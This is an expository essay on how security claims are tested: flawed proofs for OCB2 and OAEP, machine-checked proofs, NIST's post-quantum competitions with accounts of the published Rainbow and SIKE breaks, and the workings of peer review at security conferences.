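The attack always succeeds and works with any block cipher. Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, traced the error to the step where Rogaway combined two results: that the masked cipher is safe under the condition, and that OCB2 is safe if its masked cipher is ideal. To combine them, he needed to show that OCB2 always meets the condition, but he dealt with this only briefly.

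The error stood for almost fourteen years, nine of them in an international standard, even though several teams had published analyses of OCB. Inoue and Minematsu noticed a small flaw while rereading the proofs for educational purposes. They believed the design was sound, so they first tried to repair the flaw. Within weeks of their announcement, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata showed that an attacker could also read encrypted messages.

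In January 2019 the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), advised people to stop using OCB2, and ISO (2020) removed it from the next edition of the standard. The repair adds the mask after the cipher for the last block too, which requires only one extra XOR but makes the new version incompatible with the old. The attack does not affect OCB2's predecessor or its successor, OCB3. However, *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2024) reports a small flaw in OCB3's proof, which also comes from a condition left implicit.

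### Whether "provable security" deserves the name

Koblitz and Menezes questioned the value of such proofs long before OCB2 was broken. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they grant that the formal results sometimes agree with common sense, but argue that in other cases there are informal but convincing reasons to reject what the "proofs" suggest. They conclude that theorems and proofs in the style of pure mathematics often have limited relevance to cryptography and lead to confusing and misleading papers. In a sequel (2006), they give examples of how hard it is to interpret a reduction.

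Oded Goldreich, a theorist who had written dozens of papers of the kind Koblitz and Menezes criticised, called their claims "utterly wrong". In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), he argues that cryptography needs rigour more than any other discipline does. Intuition can help a designer who knows the conditions in which a system will run, but an attacker chooses those conditions after the designer has finished, so the designer's intuition about what will happen is of little use. He accuses them of accepting rigorous analysis when it suits their intuition and ignoring it otherwise.

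Goldreich argues that although every security proof needs an assumption, proving a system secure is better than just assuming it is, because simple assumptions are easier to judge than complicated ones. His example is zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It seems intuitively impossible for them to exist for hard problems, but cryptographers have proved that they do, provided some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which most people find easy to believe. Goldreich's argument seems right, and it is the best reason to want a reduction even when it is loose.

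The argument became personal. Goldreich wanted the journal to label the 2007 article a position paper. Its authors refused to change the title, so the editor-in-chief added a preface that called it a position paper. Koblitz then made his case in the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society. On the blog Computational Complexity (2007), Jonathan Katz accused him of name-calling and of belittling a whole field. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), by Luca Trevisan, mentions that Boaz Barak and Hugo Krawczyk also sent letters to the editors.

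OAEP and OCB2 provide evidence for both sides. People found both errors by reading the proofs, and with OCB2 the faulty step led directly to the attack. This favours Goldreich, because a design with no proof would have given them no such place to look. But Inoue and Minematsu write that people widely believed in OCB2 because of its proofs, which is the kind of misplaced confidence Koblitz and Menezes had complained about. The two positions are more compatible than their tone suggests, because a proof can be an excellent way to design a system and still be a poor reason for others to stop checking it. Both sides also question the term "provable security". Koblitz and Menezes put it in quotation marks, and Goldreich calls it inappropriate because a claim of security that nobody has established is only a conjecture.

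### Whether an attack can refute a proof

Herley's point that no observation can establish security seems not to apply to proofs, which don't rest on observation. In the later paper *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and Paul van Oorschot review what the history and philosophy of science might teach security researchers. They find little agreement on what "scientific" means in the field and argue that security claims are often unfalsifiable, meaning no possible observation would count against them.

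A security proof can make this problem worse or better, depending on how people use it. When somebody breaks a product whose design has a proof, its defenders can reply that the attacker did something outside the security game used in the proof, that the hardness assumption was false, or that a programmer made a mistake. In each case the theorem remains true. If the defenders still tell customers that the product is "provably secure", they are using a mathematical statement to support a claim about the world, and no evidence can count against that claim.

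A security proof commits its author to an exact claim, and an attack of the kind the proof rules out refutes that claim. Rogaway's theorem was that nobody could forge OCB2 messages without breaking the underlying block cipher. Inoue and Minematsu forged them without breaking the cipher, so neither a weak cipher nor a programming error could explain the failure.

### What a machine can check

Minematsu concluded that the quality of a proof matters, and that active checking by third parties matters even more. Computers can now do part of this checking. In a proof assistant, the author writes out every step in a formal language, and the software rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes EasyCrypt, a proof assistant designed for cryptography. Researchers have used it to verify encryption schemes, signatures and electronic voting protocols,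 and have also used it on ML-KEM, an American standard for agreeing on keys that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

The main obstacle has been labour, because the author must spell out everything that a paper proof leaves to the reader. *ShannonProver* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that does much of this work. A cryptographer supplies the protocol and the security definitions. The agents divide the main theorem into intermediate games and smaller claims, and write EasyCrypt proofs of those claims. In case studies that included ChaChaPoly1305, a widely used form of authenticated encryption, the system finished within hours work that had taken experts weeks or months. These are the developers' own results, on schemes that people had already proved secure, so they don't show how the system would do with a new design.

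With machine checking of this kind, readers no longer have to trust the reasoning that connects the assumption to the definition, which is where the proofs of OAEP and OCB2 went wrong. They still have to trust the other three things, but this reasoning is more basic. EasyCrypt would probably have stopped Rogaway at the step he skipped, because he would have had to show that OCB2 always met the condition.

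Other projects reduce the trust that users must place in the implementation, because they can show that the code does what the design requires. According to *Formalization of security*, Almeida and colleagues used the CompCert compiler to extend the proof of RSA-OAEP to assembly code, the instructions that a processor runs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) is part of the same effort and covers programs written in Rust.

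However carefully a machine checks a security proof, the hardness assumption remains a belief, and so does the claim that the security definition fits its purpose. A cryptographer has to write the game that defines security, and if that game is the wrong one, the software will still accept a correct proof about it.

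## Testing a design by years of public attack

People trust RSA because decades of attacks have failed to break it. But a large enough quantum computer could factor the numbers on which RSA depends, so its replacements have to rely on other problems, some of them much less studied. These replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but should resist attackers with quantum computers. They had no comparable record of surviving attacks when NIST began organising public attempts to break them in December 2016. NIST publishes the candidate designs, invites anyone to attack them, and decides every year or two which ones to keep.

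### From 69 designs to five

NIST accepted 69 designs at the end of 2017. It kept 26 of them for a second round in January 2019 and 15 for a third in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose four to standardise and advanced four others to a fourth round, from which it picked HQC in March 2025.

Each candidate either lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open line or produces digital signatures, which show who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) lists the four designs chosen in 2022 as Kyber, for agreeing on keys, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+, for signatures. All except SPHINCS+ rely on problems about structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical problem is to find the shortest step from one grid point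 to another.

NIST ranks candidates first by security, then by speed and the size of keys and signatures, and then by qualities such as simplicity and flexibility. An attack that doesn't break a design can still count against it if the attack casts doubt on the design's underlying assumption or looks as if somebody could improve it. NIST can also drop a design just because it is large or slow. The number of designs it has dropped is therefore a poor guide to how many were unsound.

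The designs that NIST kept are more informative. All 15 third-round candidates had already survived more than two years of public attack, yet at least two of them, Rainbow and SIKE, were broken in 2022.

### Rainbow

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the Rainbow signature scheme in 2005, and it was one of the last three signature schemes in the main competition. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens recovered a secret key from a public key in 53 hours on average.

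Rainbow's public key is a list of equations that multiply unknowns together in pairs. The smallest version in the second round had 64 equations in 96 unknowns and used arithmetic on only 16 numbers. To sign a message, the signer finds values for the unknowns that make the equations produce an output determined by the message. Nobody knows a fast way to do this when the equations are random. The signer can do it because he built the equations around a hidden set of inputs, each of which makes every equation equal zero. An attacker who finds this set can uncover much of the equations' hidden structure.

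1. The attacker picks an input x at random. For any other input y, he compares the output at x + y with the outputs at x and at y separately. The terms in which y multiplies itself cancel, so for a fixed x the difference is linear in y, and linear equations are easy to solve.
2. Rainbow's design forces this difference, for every y in the hidden set, into a second hidden set of the same size. A random linear map between two sets of the same size sends something other than zero to zero about once in 15 tries. So for about one x in 15, some hidden input makes the difference vanish.
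3. The attacker assumes that his x is one of these. He now has 64 linear equations that the hidden input must satisfy as well as the original ones, and he uses them to eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns. A further trick removes one more. A laptop can solve what remains in about three and a half hours.
4. If there is no solution, he tries another x. Fifteen attempts at three and a half hours each take about 53 hours.
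5. A single hidden input is enough to find the rest of the set with simple algebra. This strips away Rainbow's outer layer, and an older attack quickly breaks the inner one.

The weekend in the title is the time needed to break the second-round version. Rainbow's designers had enlarged the scheme slightly for the third round, and Beullens estimated that breaking the smallest of the new versions would take about 2^8 times as much work. That is roughly a year and a half on the same laptop, or a few days for an attacker with a few hundred machines. He also cut the estimated work for the two larger versions by a factor of about a million, but breaking them remained far beyond any computer.

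Earlier research had pointed to weaknesses in Rainbow. During the second round, other researchers found a much faster way to solve one of the problems behind it, and Ray Perlner and Daniel Smith-Tone showed that an existing attack was more efficient than people had assumed. In the third round, Beullens published an earlier set of attacks that made the smallest version about a million times easier to break. The Rainbow team replied that he had underestimated the resources needed for memory and multiplication, so the scheme still met NIST's requirements. Each reply was reasonable on its own, but together they left Rainbow in much the same position as the cipher that Schneier's client kept repairing.

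Beullens notes that Rainbow's parent scheme, Oil and Vinegar, has withstood all attacks since 1999 when its parameters are properly chosen. Rainbow added a second layer, and step 2 works because of that layer.

### SIKE

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, reached the fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted a program that broke it. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, they report that recovering a key on a single processor core took about 62 minutes for the smallest version and 20 hours and 37 minutes for the largest. The best general attack known before then needed a number of steps equal to the fourth root of a large prime, or about 2^108 for the smallest version.

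David Jao and Luca De Feo introduced SIDH, the method inside SIKE, in 2011. It uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, and isogenies, which are maps from one such curve to another that respect this addition. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Each follows a secret path of isogenies to a new curve and publishes that curve. Cryptographers believed that nobody could work out a long path from its two ends.

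Alice needs more than Bob's final curve to complete the exchange, so Bob also publishes where his path sends certain points of the starting curve. Those extra points made it possible to recover his secret path.

1. In the smallest version Bob's path has 137 steps, with about three ways to take each one. The attacker guesses the first step.
2. He constructs a path of his own, of a carefully chosen length, from the curve where that guess leads. He can do this because the standard starting curve has a special symmetry.
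3. He "glues" the curve he reaches to Bob's published curve, which produces a two-dimensional object, and from there he takes a series of steps that Bob's extra points determine.
4. If the guess was right, the object splits into two curves again at the last step. If it was wrong, it almost certainly doesn't. The attacker keeps the right guess and goes on to Bob's next step.

In 1997 Ernst Kani proved the theorem that determines when the object will split. With this test, the attacker has to try a few hundred possibilities instead of about 10^65 complete paths. A substitution alphabet has the same weakness. The early steps take the longest because the attacker may have to guess several of them together. In the attack on the largest version, the first 6 of 239 steps took about 14 of the 20.6 hours.

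Kani's theorem was published 14 years before SIDH, and another 11 years passed before anyone used it to break the scheme. Cryptographers already knew that the extra points carried some risk. In their slides for Eurocrypt 2023, Castryck and Decru list an earlier attack on versions in which Alice's and Bob's paths had very different lengths, and another on people who reused a SIDH key. Neither attack applied to SIKE as its designers had specified it.

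Two groups then found the weakness at almost the same time. Just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were working on related ideas. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* describes the second discovery as independent, but adds that Maino had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas. This suggests that SIDH had lasted so long partly because few people knew both subjects well enough to connect them, and that years of attacks by people without that knowledge were weak evidence that SIDH was free of this particular weakness.

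Both schemes were broken before NIST had standardised either, so in that sense the process worked. But that would not have helped anyone who had already trusted one of them with real secrets. SIKE was broken 25 days after its promotion to a late round, which shows that reaching one does not guarantee a scheme is secure.

### Checking the attackers

Other experts could check the SIKE attack by running it. By 1 August, the mathematician Sutherland (2022) had prepared a talk, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, in which he would use the program to solve Microsoft's $50,000 challenge in less than five minutes. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes how outsiders rewrote the attack for a different mathematics package. Castryck and Decru had not yet fully justified their estimate of the running time, which rested partly on plausible but unproved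 assumptions, but this hardly mattered because the program recovered the keys.

A claim about quantum computers is much harder to check. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced on 10 April 2024 a fast quantum algorithm for certain cases of "learning with errors", the problem of recovering secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. Kyber and Dilithium depend on close relatives of this problem for their security. Through known reductions, Chen's algorithm would also have solved approximate versions of the shortest-step problem for every lattice. In *That IACR preprint*, the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2024) called it "an extremely big deal" if correct, though he noted that it didn't quite break the main lattice schemes.

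No existing machine could run the algorithm, so people had to check it by reading the paper. The same day, a user signing as D P (2024) asked on NIST's public forum whether the algorithm was valid and how much danger current designs were in. The first replies dealt with the danger. Chen's method needed the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps round to zero, to be large compared with the size of the problem, and Kyber's modulus of 3,329 was much too small. Danilo Gligoroski pointed out that Dilithium's modulus of 8,380,417 seemed to meet a simple version of this condition. Yunlei Zhao replied that the full condition was stricter and that Dilithium didn't meet it.

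Divesh Aggarwal thought this discussion was premature. He wrote that if the result was right, others would extend it and break most lattice schemes anyway, so the important thing was to check it. His advice was sound, because a small gap between an attack and a deployed system is weak protection once the attack exists, as Rainbow's designers had found.

Criticism of the paper needed checking as well. On 16 April, Shmueli (2024) submitted *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* to the ePrint archive, claiming to have found an error in the paper, but withdrew the note on 19 April. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently told Chen about a bug in the ninth step of the algorithm. In a note added to the paper, which Schneier (2024) quotes in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Chen thanked them both, said he didn't know how to fix the bug and gave up the main claim,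 which had lasted eight days. He left the rest of the paper online, and others have since tried to repair the faulty step.

Before the error came to light, Schneier had written that the result didn't surprise him, because lattice schemes had not received nearly enough analysis for anyone to be confident in them. The retraction removes one reason to doubt lattices, and an able researcher's failure to break them is a little evidence in their favour, but Schneier's objection still applies because the amount of earlier analysis hasn't changed.

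### What survival shows when attention is uneven

Wu and Vidick found the error in Chen's paper in eight days, while the errors in the proofs of OAEP and OCB2 went unnoticed for six and fourteen years. Chen's mathematics was no easier, but the paper threatened the schemes that NIST had just chosen, so much of the field read it at once. Few people had a reason to reread the OAEP and OCB2 proofs, which everyone believed. We can therefore learn little from how long a claim has survived unless we know who was examining it.

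Rainbow's history can be used to put rough figures on this. The design was 17 years old when Beullens broke it, but he writes that work on attacking it had seemed to settle down after 2008 and resumed only because of NIST's competition. That leaves about seven years of serious attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert initially gives a design an even chance of being sound, and that researchers have a one in five chance of breaking a flawed design in each year of serious attention.

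- After 17 such years, a flawed design would still be standing with probability 0.8^17, or about 2 per cent. The expert should be about 98 per cent confident that the design is sound.
- After seven such years, the probability is 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent, and the expert should be only about 83 per cent confident.

An expert who counted calendar years would thus put the chance of a flaw at 2 per cent when it should be 17.

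The calculation gives a design too much credit for surviving, because it assumes that each year of study is equally likely to uncover the flaw. SIKE shows how this assumption can fail. If everyone who studies a design has the same training, their attempts overlap, and the tenth year may add little to the ninth. Study by people trained in other areas of mathematics is worth more. NIST's criteria partly allow for this. In its later contest for signatures, NIST considered the quantity, quality and maturity of the analysis each candidate had received, including work on similar schemes. This is a better measure than age, but it leaves much to judgement.

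Better tools would also make past scrutiny weaker evidence of security, as they did for curl's much-reviewed code in 2026. If AI systems became as useful in cryptanalysis, a design's survival up to then would be less reason to expect it to stay secure. Attacks like the one on SIKE might become easier first, because they depend on noticing that an old theorem applies to a new problem, and a machine can draw on far more of the literature than any one person knows. But the problems behind leading schemes have been deliberately attacked much more than most software, so there may be fewer easy attacks left to find. A design that withstood attack by both people and AI systems would have stronger evidence behind it than any design has now.

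### The contest for additional signatures

NIST has responded to this uncertainty by trying not to depend on one kind of mathematics. Two of the three signature schemes it chose in 2022 relied on structured lattices, and no other signature schemes remained in the main competition. That July it announced a new contest for signature schemes, particularly ones that didn't rely on structured lattices, or that had short signatures and were quick to check.

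Fifty entries arrived by the deadline of 1 June 2023, and NIST accepted 40, deliberately ignoring security at this stage. Alagic and colleagues explain that an entry needed only a written specification, working code, test results to compare against, and statements about intellectual property. NIST encouraged proofs of security but required only a summary of the known attacks, with an estimate of the work each would take. These demands resemble Schneier's advice to amateurs, except that NIST was willing to publish a weak design and let others break it.

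Besides being secure, a new lattice scheme was supposed to have at least one large performance advantage over both Dilithium and Falcon, and any other new scheme needed one over SPHINCS+. After more than a year of public comment, NIST kept 14 candidates in October 2024. It chose a few partly because their designs were unusual and elegant, which gives unfamiliar ideas a chance to attract more study.

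NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (14 May 2026) reports that NIST narrowed the field again, 18 months after the previous cut. The table groups the nine remaining candidates by the categories NIST used in the first round.

| What the scheme relies on | July 2023 | October 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations in many unknowns, as in Rainbow | 10 | 4 | 4 |
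| Proofs in which the signer simulates several parties ("MPC-in-the-head") | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Lattices | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Error-correcting codes | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary ciphers and hash functions | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Isogenies, as in SIKE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 14 | 9 |

Two of the MPC-in-the-head entries merged after the first round, so 15 of the original 40 survived it, as 14 schemes.

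Both families that suffered famous breaks in 2022 are still in the contest. An attack on one design discredits related designs only if they share the weakness. The isogeny scheme, SQIsign, doesn't publish the extra points that revealed Bob's path. The four schemes related to Rainbow are UOV, which is the old Oil and Vinegar design, and three variants of it called QR-UOV, SNOVA and MAYO, the last designed by Beullens, who broke Rainbow.

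Of the four, UOV has the longest record under public attack. The variants add structure to shrink UOV's very large public keys, and UOV's record is evidence for their security only to the extent that this structure gives attackers nothing new to use. Rainbow was also built on UOV, and attackers broke it through the part its designers had added.

Limited attention is a problem in this contest too, because forty schemes at once are a lot for a small field to study and some candidates have kept changing. In December 2025, NIST's Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, thanked people for analysing the candidates, particularly the significantly revised ones, and asked them to keep looking for attacks and for errors in specifications and proofs. After a scheme is revised, earlier attacks may not apply to it, and some of the earlier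 evidence that it was safe no longer applies either.

The third round should last about two years, according to HSToday's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms for Third Review*, and the teams may again submit changes to their designs. A late change could fix a known weakness, but analysts will have had less time to study the change than the rest of the scheme.

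## How conferences and workshops review novel ideas

NIST can ask a whole field to attack a design, but few ideas get that much attention. Most new work in computer security goes to a conference, where a program committee decides within a few months whether to publish it. The four leading conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Papers they accept gain expert readers, some of whom may try to break the ideas.

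### From submission to decision

All four follow much the same procedure, which Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues outline in *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (2022). The dates here are for the first of two submission rounds for the 2027 symposium and come from USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026).

1. The authors submit a paper without their names on it (25 August 2026). The chairs reject papers that break the rules or have no clear bearing on security.
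2. Committee members bid for the papers they would like to review. The chairs then assign the papers, mainly by reading abstracts and introductions and matching them to people's expertise. The authors don't learn who their reviewers are.
3. The first reviewers write their reports, and the weakest papers go no further (6 October).
4. The remaining papers get more reviews, usually three to five in all. The authors can answer the reviewers in a short rebuttal (5 to 12 November).
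5. The reviewers discuss the paper, mostly online, and decide (3 December). They can accept it, reject it, or accept it on condition that a committee member, called a shepherd, approves some changes.

The whole process takes 100 days, but reviewers spend only a small part of that time on each paper. NDSS (2025) reports that 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews of 1,311 valid submissions, which is just under three reviews per paper and about 22 per member. The committee accepted 211 papers, or 16 per cent. In 2026, IEEE S&P accepted 253 of 1,995 papers, or about 13 per cent, according to *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a post by a member of its committee.

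Andreas Zeller, a software engineering researcher who reviewed for CCS in 2021, could finish two reviews on a good day. At that speed, three reviews of a paper take about a day and a half of expert work. That is less than the 40 hours it took to break the cipher of Schneier's client, so acceptance by a leading conference is weak evidence that an idea is sound. Acceptance means that a few experts found the paper worth reading and saw no decisive fault in it.

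### What reviewers look for

Soneji and colleagues carried out the first interview study of how security committees judge papers. They listed 585 people who had served on the committees of leading conferences between 2015 and 2019, kept the 313 who had served at least twice, and randomly invited 70 of them. Twenty-one agreed to an interview, and 12 of those had chaired a committee. The interviews took place between November 2019 and March 2020 and lasted 45 minutes on average.

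An interviewer asked 21 reviewers what criteria they used to judge papers. Nineteen mentioned novelty, nine correctness, seven the experiments or other evaluation, and six the writing. No more than four reviewers mentioned any one of the 12 other criteria.

Reviewers agree about novelty partly because they use the same word for different things. One reviewer wanted a new problem or a new solution to an old one, and another wanted a new method, a new attack or something previously unknown. A third judged novelty by how interesting the paper was, while a fourth counted anything that had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The 19 also include people who spoke only of improving on earlier work or of choosing a good research problem. A paper called "not novel" may therefore have failed any of several tests.

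Fewer than half the reviewers mentioned correctness. The question was open, so the others may have left it out because they took it for granted. One reviewer who did mention it said that nothing else in a paper matters if the paper is wrong.

In interviews, the reviewers named 52 "red flags" that could get a paper rejected, including a missing threat model, a badly chosen benchmark, claims that the results don't support, ignorance of related work, and bad grammar. Soneji and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have a clearer idea of what to reject than of what to accept. Comparing the number of red flags with the number of acceptance criteria is weak evidence for this, because a single criterion such as correctness can cover many faults, including mistakes in the method, formulas and technical details. Two reviewers gave more direct evidence when they said that their colleagues may look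 for reasons to reject papers because the conferences are so competitive. Doing so would especially hurt new ideas, since an early version of a sound idea is likely to raise several red flags.

An unfamiliar idea also needs a competent reviewer. Two interviewees said that if they were sent a paper from outside their area, it almost certainly didn't suit the conference, and the chairs had assigned it to them only because somebody had to review it. One of them added that a conference is probably the wrong audience for a paper that nobody on its committee can review properly. This reasoning makes sense for a paper on an unrelated subject, but it works badly for an idea that connects two fields. The committee may have nobody who knows both, just as few of the people who studied SIDH knew both of the fields involved.

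### How much depends on chance

The interviewees complained most often that decisions seem random. They thought that reviewers agree about the best and worst papers, but that whether the rest are accepted depends on who reviews them and how the discussion goes. One strong supporter or opponent can decide the outcome, and junior reviewers may be afraid to contradict senior ones.

Authors can take advantage of this by sending a rejected paper to the next conference without changing it. One interviewee, who had chaired a committee, wouldn't blame them, because their jobs may depend on publishing and the method works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a middling paper has a one in five chance at each attempt, and that each committee decides independently. Its chance of acceptance is then

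1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 59 per cent after four attempts, and

1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 83 per cent after eight.

If so, one rejection is weak evidence about a middling paper, and its eventual acceptance may mainly reflect its authors' persistence. Each submission also takes about three reviews, which leaves the committees less time for other papers.

Experienced reviewers told the interviewers that they believe chance matters, but the interviews don't measure how much. To measure that, a conference would have to give the same papers to two separate committees and compare their decisions. The sample is also small and may not be typical. Of the 70 people invited, 49 declined or never replied, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Soneji and colleagues acknowledge the non-response and add that interviewees may have forgotten details or presented themselves favourably. Thirteen of the 21 interviewees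 spoke negatively about the review system and only four positively, which is good evidence of discontent among reviewers but not a reliable estimate of how common it is.

Zeller's account suggests one way chance can affect review. In 2021 he reviewed for CCS and for leading conferences in software engineering and programming languages. At CCS, only about half of the reviews had arrived by the day they were due to go to authors. Discussions were short, and his fellow reviewers seemed willing to accept any majority view to end the process. At the programming languages conference, by contrast, he began as one paper's only supporter against three opponents, and after much discussion it moved towards acceptance. An unconventional idea may well start with only one supporter, so it is at a greater disadvantage when reviewers are too tired to argue. Zeller warns that he saw only a small fraction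 of each conference's papers.

### Defences that may soon be broken

Many new defences are heuristic, which means that they make attacks harder without any proof that they prevent them. For example, an operating system can rearrange a program's memory each time the program starts, so that an attacker has to guess where things are. Simha Sethumadhavan, who has served on nearly twenty committees in computer architecture and security, discusses an objection to such defences on the blog Computer Architecture Today. His invented reviewer, "Rev. B", sees little value in accepting them because somebody will break them before the next conference.

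Sethumadhavan replies that several broken defences may be combined in ways that defeat an attacker. Whether this works depends on how the defences fail. If three defences each stop 70 per cent of attacks and fail independently, only 0.3^3, or 2.7 per cent, of attacks get past all three. But an attacker who knows about all three can look for one attack that avoids them all. If the defences share a weakness, such an attack may be no harder to find than an attack on one of them, in which case the other two add nothing. The chance of combining partial defences is therefore a good reason to publish them if their authors explain what each fails to stop, so that others can choose defences with different weaknesses. Sethumadhavan doesn't give an example of broken defences that succeeded together.

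Sethumadhavan's better argument is that not every attacker is as capable as the strongest one. People build houses to keep out petty thieves without making them able to withstand a nuclear attack. Simple attacks on computers also remain common after researchers publish advanced ones, because advanced attacks take a lot of engineering to carry out. A cheap defence that stops only simple attacks can therefore be worth having. Sethumadhavan makes an exception for advanced attacks that can be automated and work on a large class of systems. This exception probably covers more attacks now that AI tools can easily write working demonstrations of flaws.

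Rev. B is applying a standard that suits ciphers better than it suits these defences. Users can easily replace a weak cipher with a good one, but the alternative to a defence for existing software is often no defence at all. Sethumadhavan proposes asking how much a defence improves on the best existing one against the same attacker, which seems the right test. The presumption of insecurity should still limit a paper's claims, but a committee can publish a partial defence without declaring it safe.

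It is hard to know how common Rev. B's attitude is. Sethumadhavan says that nobody fits the whole caricature, though he occasionally sees traces of it. Payer (2019) worried about something similar after the committee meeting for NDSS 2020. He had bid on 53 papers, mostly about software and systems security, and only six were accepted or sent back for major revision. He thought reviewers in his area enjoyed finding flaws too much, and urged them to look for reasons to accept papers and worry less about letting in an occasional bad one. His figures don't show that the area was treated more harshly than others. At the conference-wide rate of 18 per cent, nine or ten of the 53 would have got that far, and a difference of three or four could easily be chance.

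At least one reviewer whom Soneji and colleagues interviewed thought that leading conferences favour attacks over defences. Even so, finding a real flaw no longer guarantees acceptance. *Reviewing at S&P 2026* is one reviewer's account of reviewing 20 papers, most of which used AI to look for unknown vulnerabilities. Many found real ones, but the committee accepted only two papers. The reviewer writes that almost all the rejected papers lacked a clear research question, a careful threat model or a method that others could check. One of the accepted papers was also weak in these respects, but the vulnerabilities it reported were exceptionally serious.

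If AI tools make software flaws easier to find, Schneier's advice that newcomers should earn attention by breaking things is less useful for software than it was in 1998. Committees would also have good reason to ask for more than a list of flaws. Designers can learn what to avoid from a paper that explains why a whole class of systems has the same flaw.

### What has changed since the interviews

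Adam Doupé, who co-wrote the interview study and had reviewed about 800 papers, discussed later developments in a keynote talk, *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (2025). The abstract describes this part of the talk as "(hopefully informed) opinion" rather than research.

The most obvious change is the increase in submissions. The four conferences together received 3,039 in 2020, while USENIX Security alone received 2,385 for 2025. Its chairs rejected 350 of these for breaking the submission rules. They also reported that six people were each named as authors on 20 or more submissions, with one on 36 and another on 39. The chairs questioned how much such people could have contributed to each paper.

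USENIX has since limited each author to seven papers per round. If an author submits more, the chairs keep the seven with the lowest submission numbers, whatever their quality. Doupé objects that such a limit assumes every author has about the same chance of acceptance, when some prolific authors do much better than average. He also thinks it encourages bad behaviour, such as a professor who has reached the limit delaying a student's paper or taking his own name off it. Without his name, the chairs can't see his conflicts of interest and may send the paper to a reviewer who should not judge it. Doupé would rather make authors state what each contributed.

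Conferences have also tried giving authors a chance to revise. Several interviewees liked this because it allowed reviewers to ask for improvements instead of rejecting a promising paper. The NDSS 2025 committee eventually accepted 87.3 per cent of the papers it had sent back for major revision. It would presumably have rejected many of these if its only choices had been to accept or reject. Revisions take up reviewers' time, however. USENIX still allowed major revisions in 2025, but its call for 2027 does not mention them, and a paper rejected in the first round can't be submitted to the second. This may well save its own committee work, but some rejected papers will go to other conferences, where new reviewers will have to start again.

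IEEE S&P now publishes a statement of up to 500 words with each accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The authors can publish a reply of the same length. The statement helps anyone who wants to attack or build on the work, because it shows where the reviewers had doubts. The statements cover only accepted papers, so outsiders still can't search the rejected ones for sound ideas.

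Reviewers can also check more than they could before. None of the CCS papers that Zeller reviewed in 2021 came with data or code that would let others repeat the work. USENIX now requires authors to submit such material with the paper or explain why they can't. It allows them to use AI but treats invented references and results as misconduct, and it has published the software it will use to check references.

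There is little evidence about which of these changes improve decisions. Soneji and colleagues found that chairs base rule changes on their own knowledge, intuition and conversations with reviewers. Dralle and Stock, who examined ethics policies at the same four conferences, also note that procedures for reviewing research ethics have had little testing. USENIX made an ethics section compulsory, then made it optional again for 2027. A conference could learn more by trying a new rule on a random half of its submissions and comparing the results.

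### The New Security Paradigms Workshop

SoS-VO's *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NCSW 2024)* describes the New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW) as a forum for important research that does not suit mainstream security conferences. NSPW papers criticise existing practice or propose new approaches that are sometimes controversial and "often immature". A reviewer at a large conference might reject such a paper for lacking experiments, but NSPW tells authors to focus on the proposed change in how people approach a security problem rather than on results.

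The workshop still selects papers through anonymous review and accepts only 10 to 12. Authors must include a short statement of why their paper suits the workshop. If the committee accepts the paper, a shepherd helps the authors revise it before the meeting. Everyone reads the papers in advance, and each paper gets an hour, most of it for discussion. After the meeting, the authors revise again in response to what they heard.

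Participants also accept a "social contract" to attend every session over two and a half days, arrive on time, stay to the end, put away laptops and phones, and eat together. Bishop, Greenwald and Locasto (2010), in *New Security Paradigms Workshop*, report that the workshop encourages ideas that authors might consider risky elsewhere and requires everyone to give feedback constructively. These rules address several problems that reviewers at the large conferences described. A tired reviewer can't stay silent for weeks and then vote with the majority, and anyone who dislikes a paper has to explain why to its author in person.

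The drawback is that few people can take part. The 2010 workshop was limited to about 35 people. If all of them attend an hour's discussion, a single paper receives about 35 hours of expert attention, not counting time spent reading it. At NDSS in 2025, the average submission received fewer than three reviews and about seven comments in discussion. A large conference could not copy the workshop's method, because an hour for each of the 1,995 papers submitted to IEEE S&P for 2026 would take about 250 eight-hour days.

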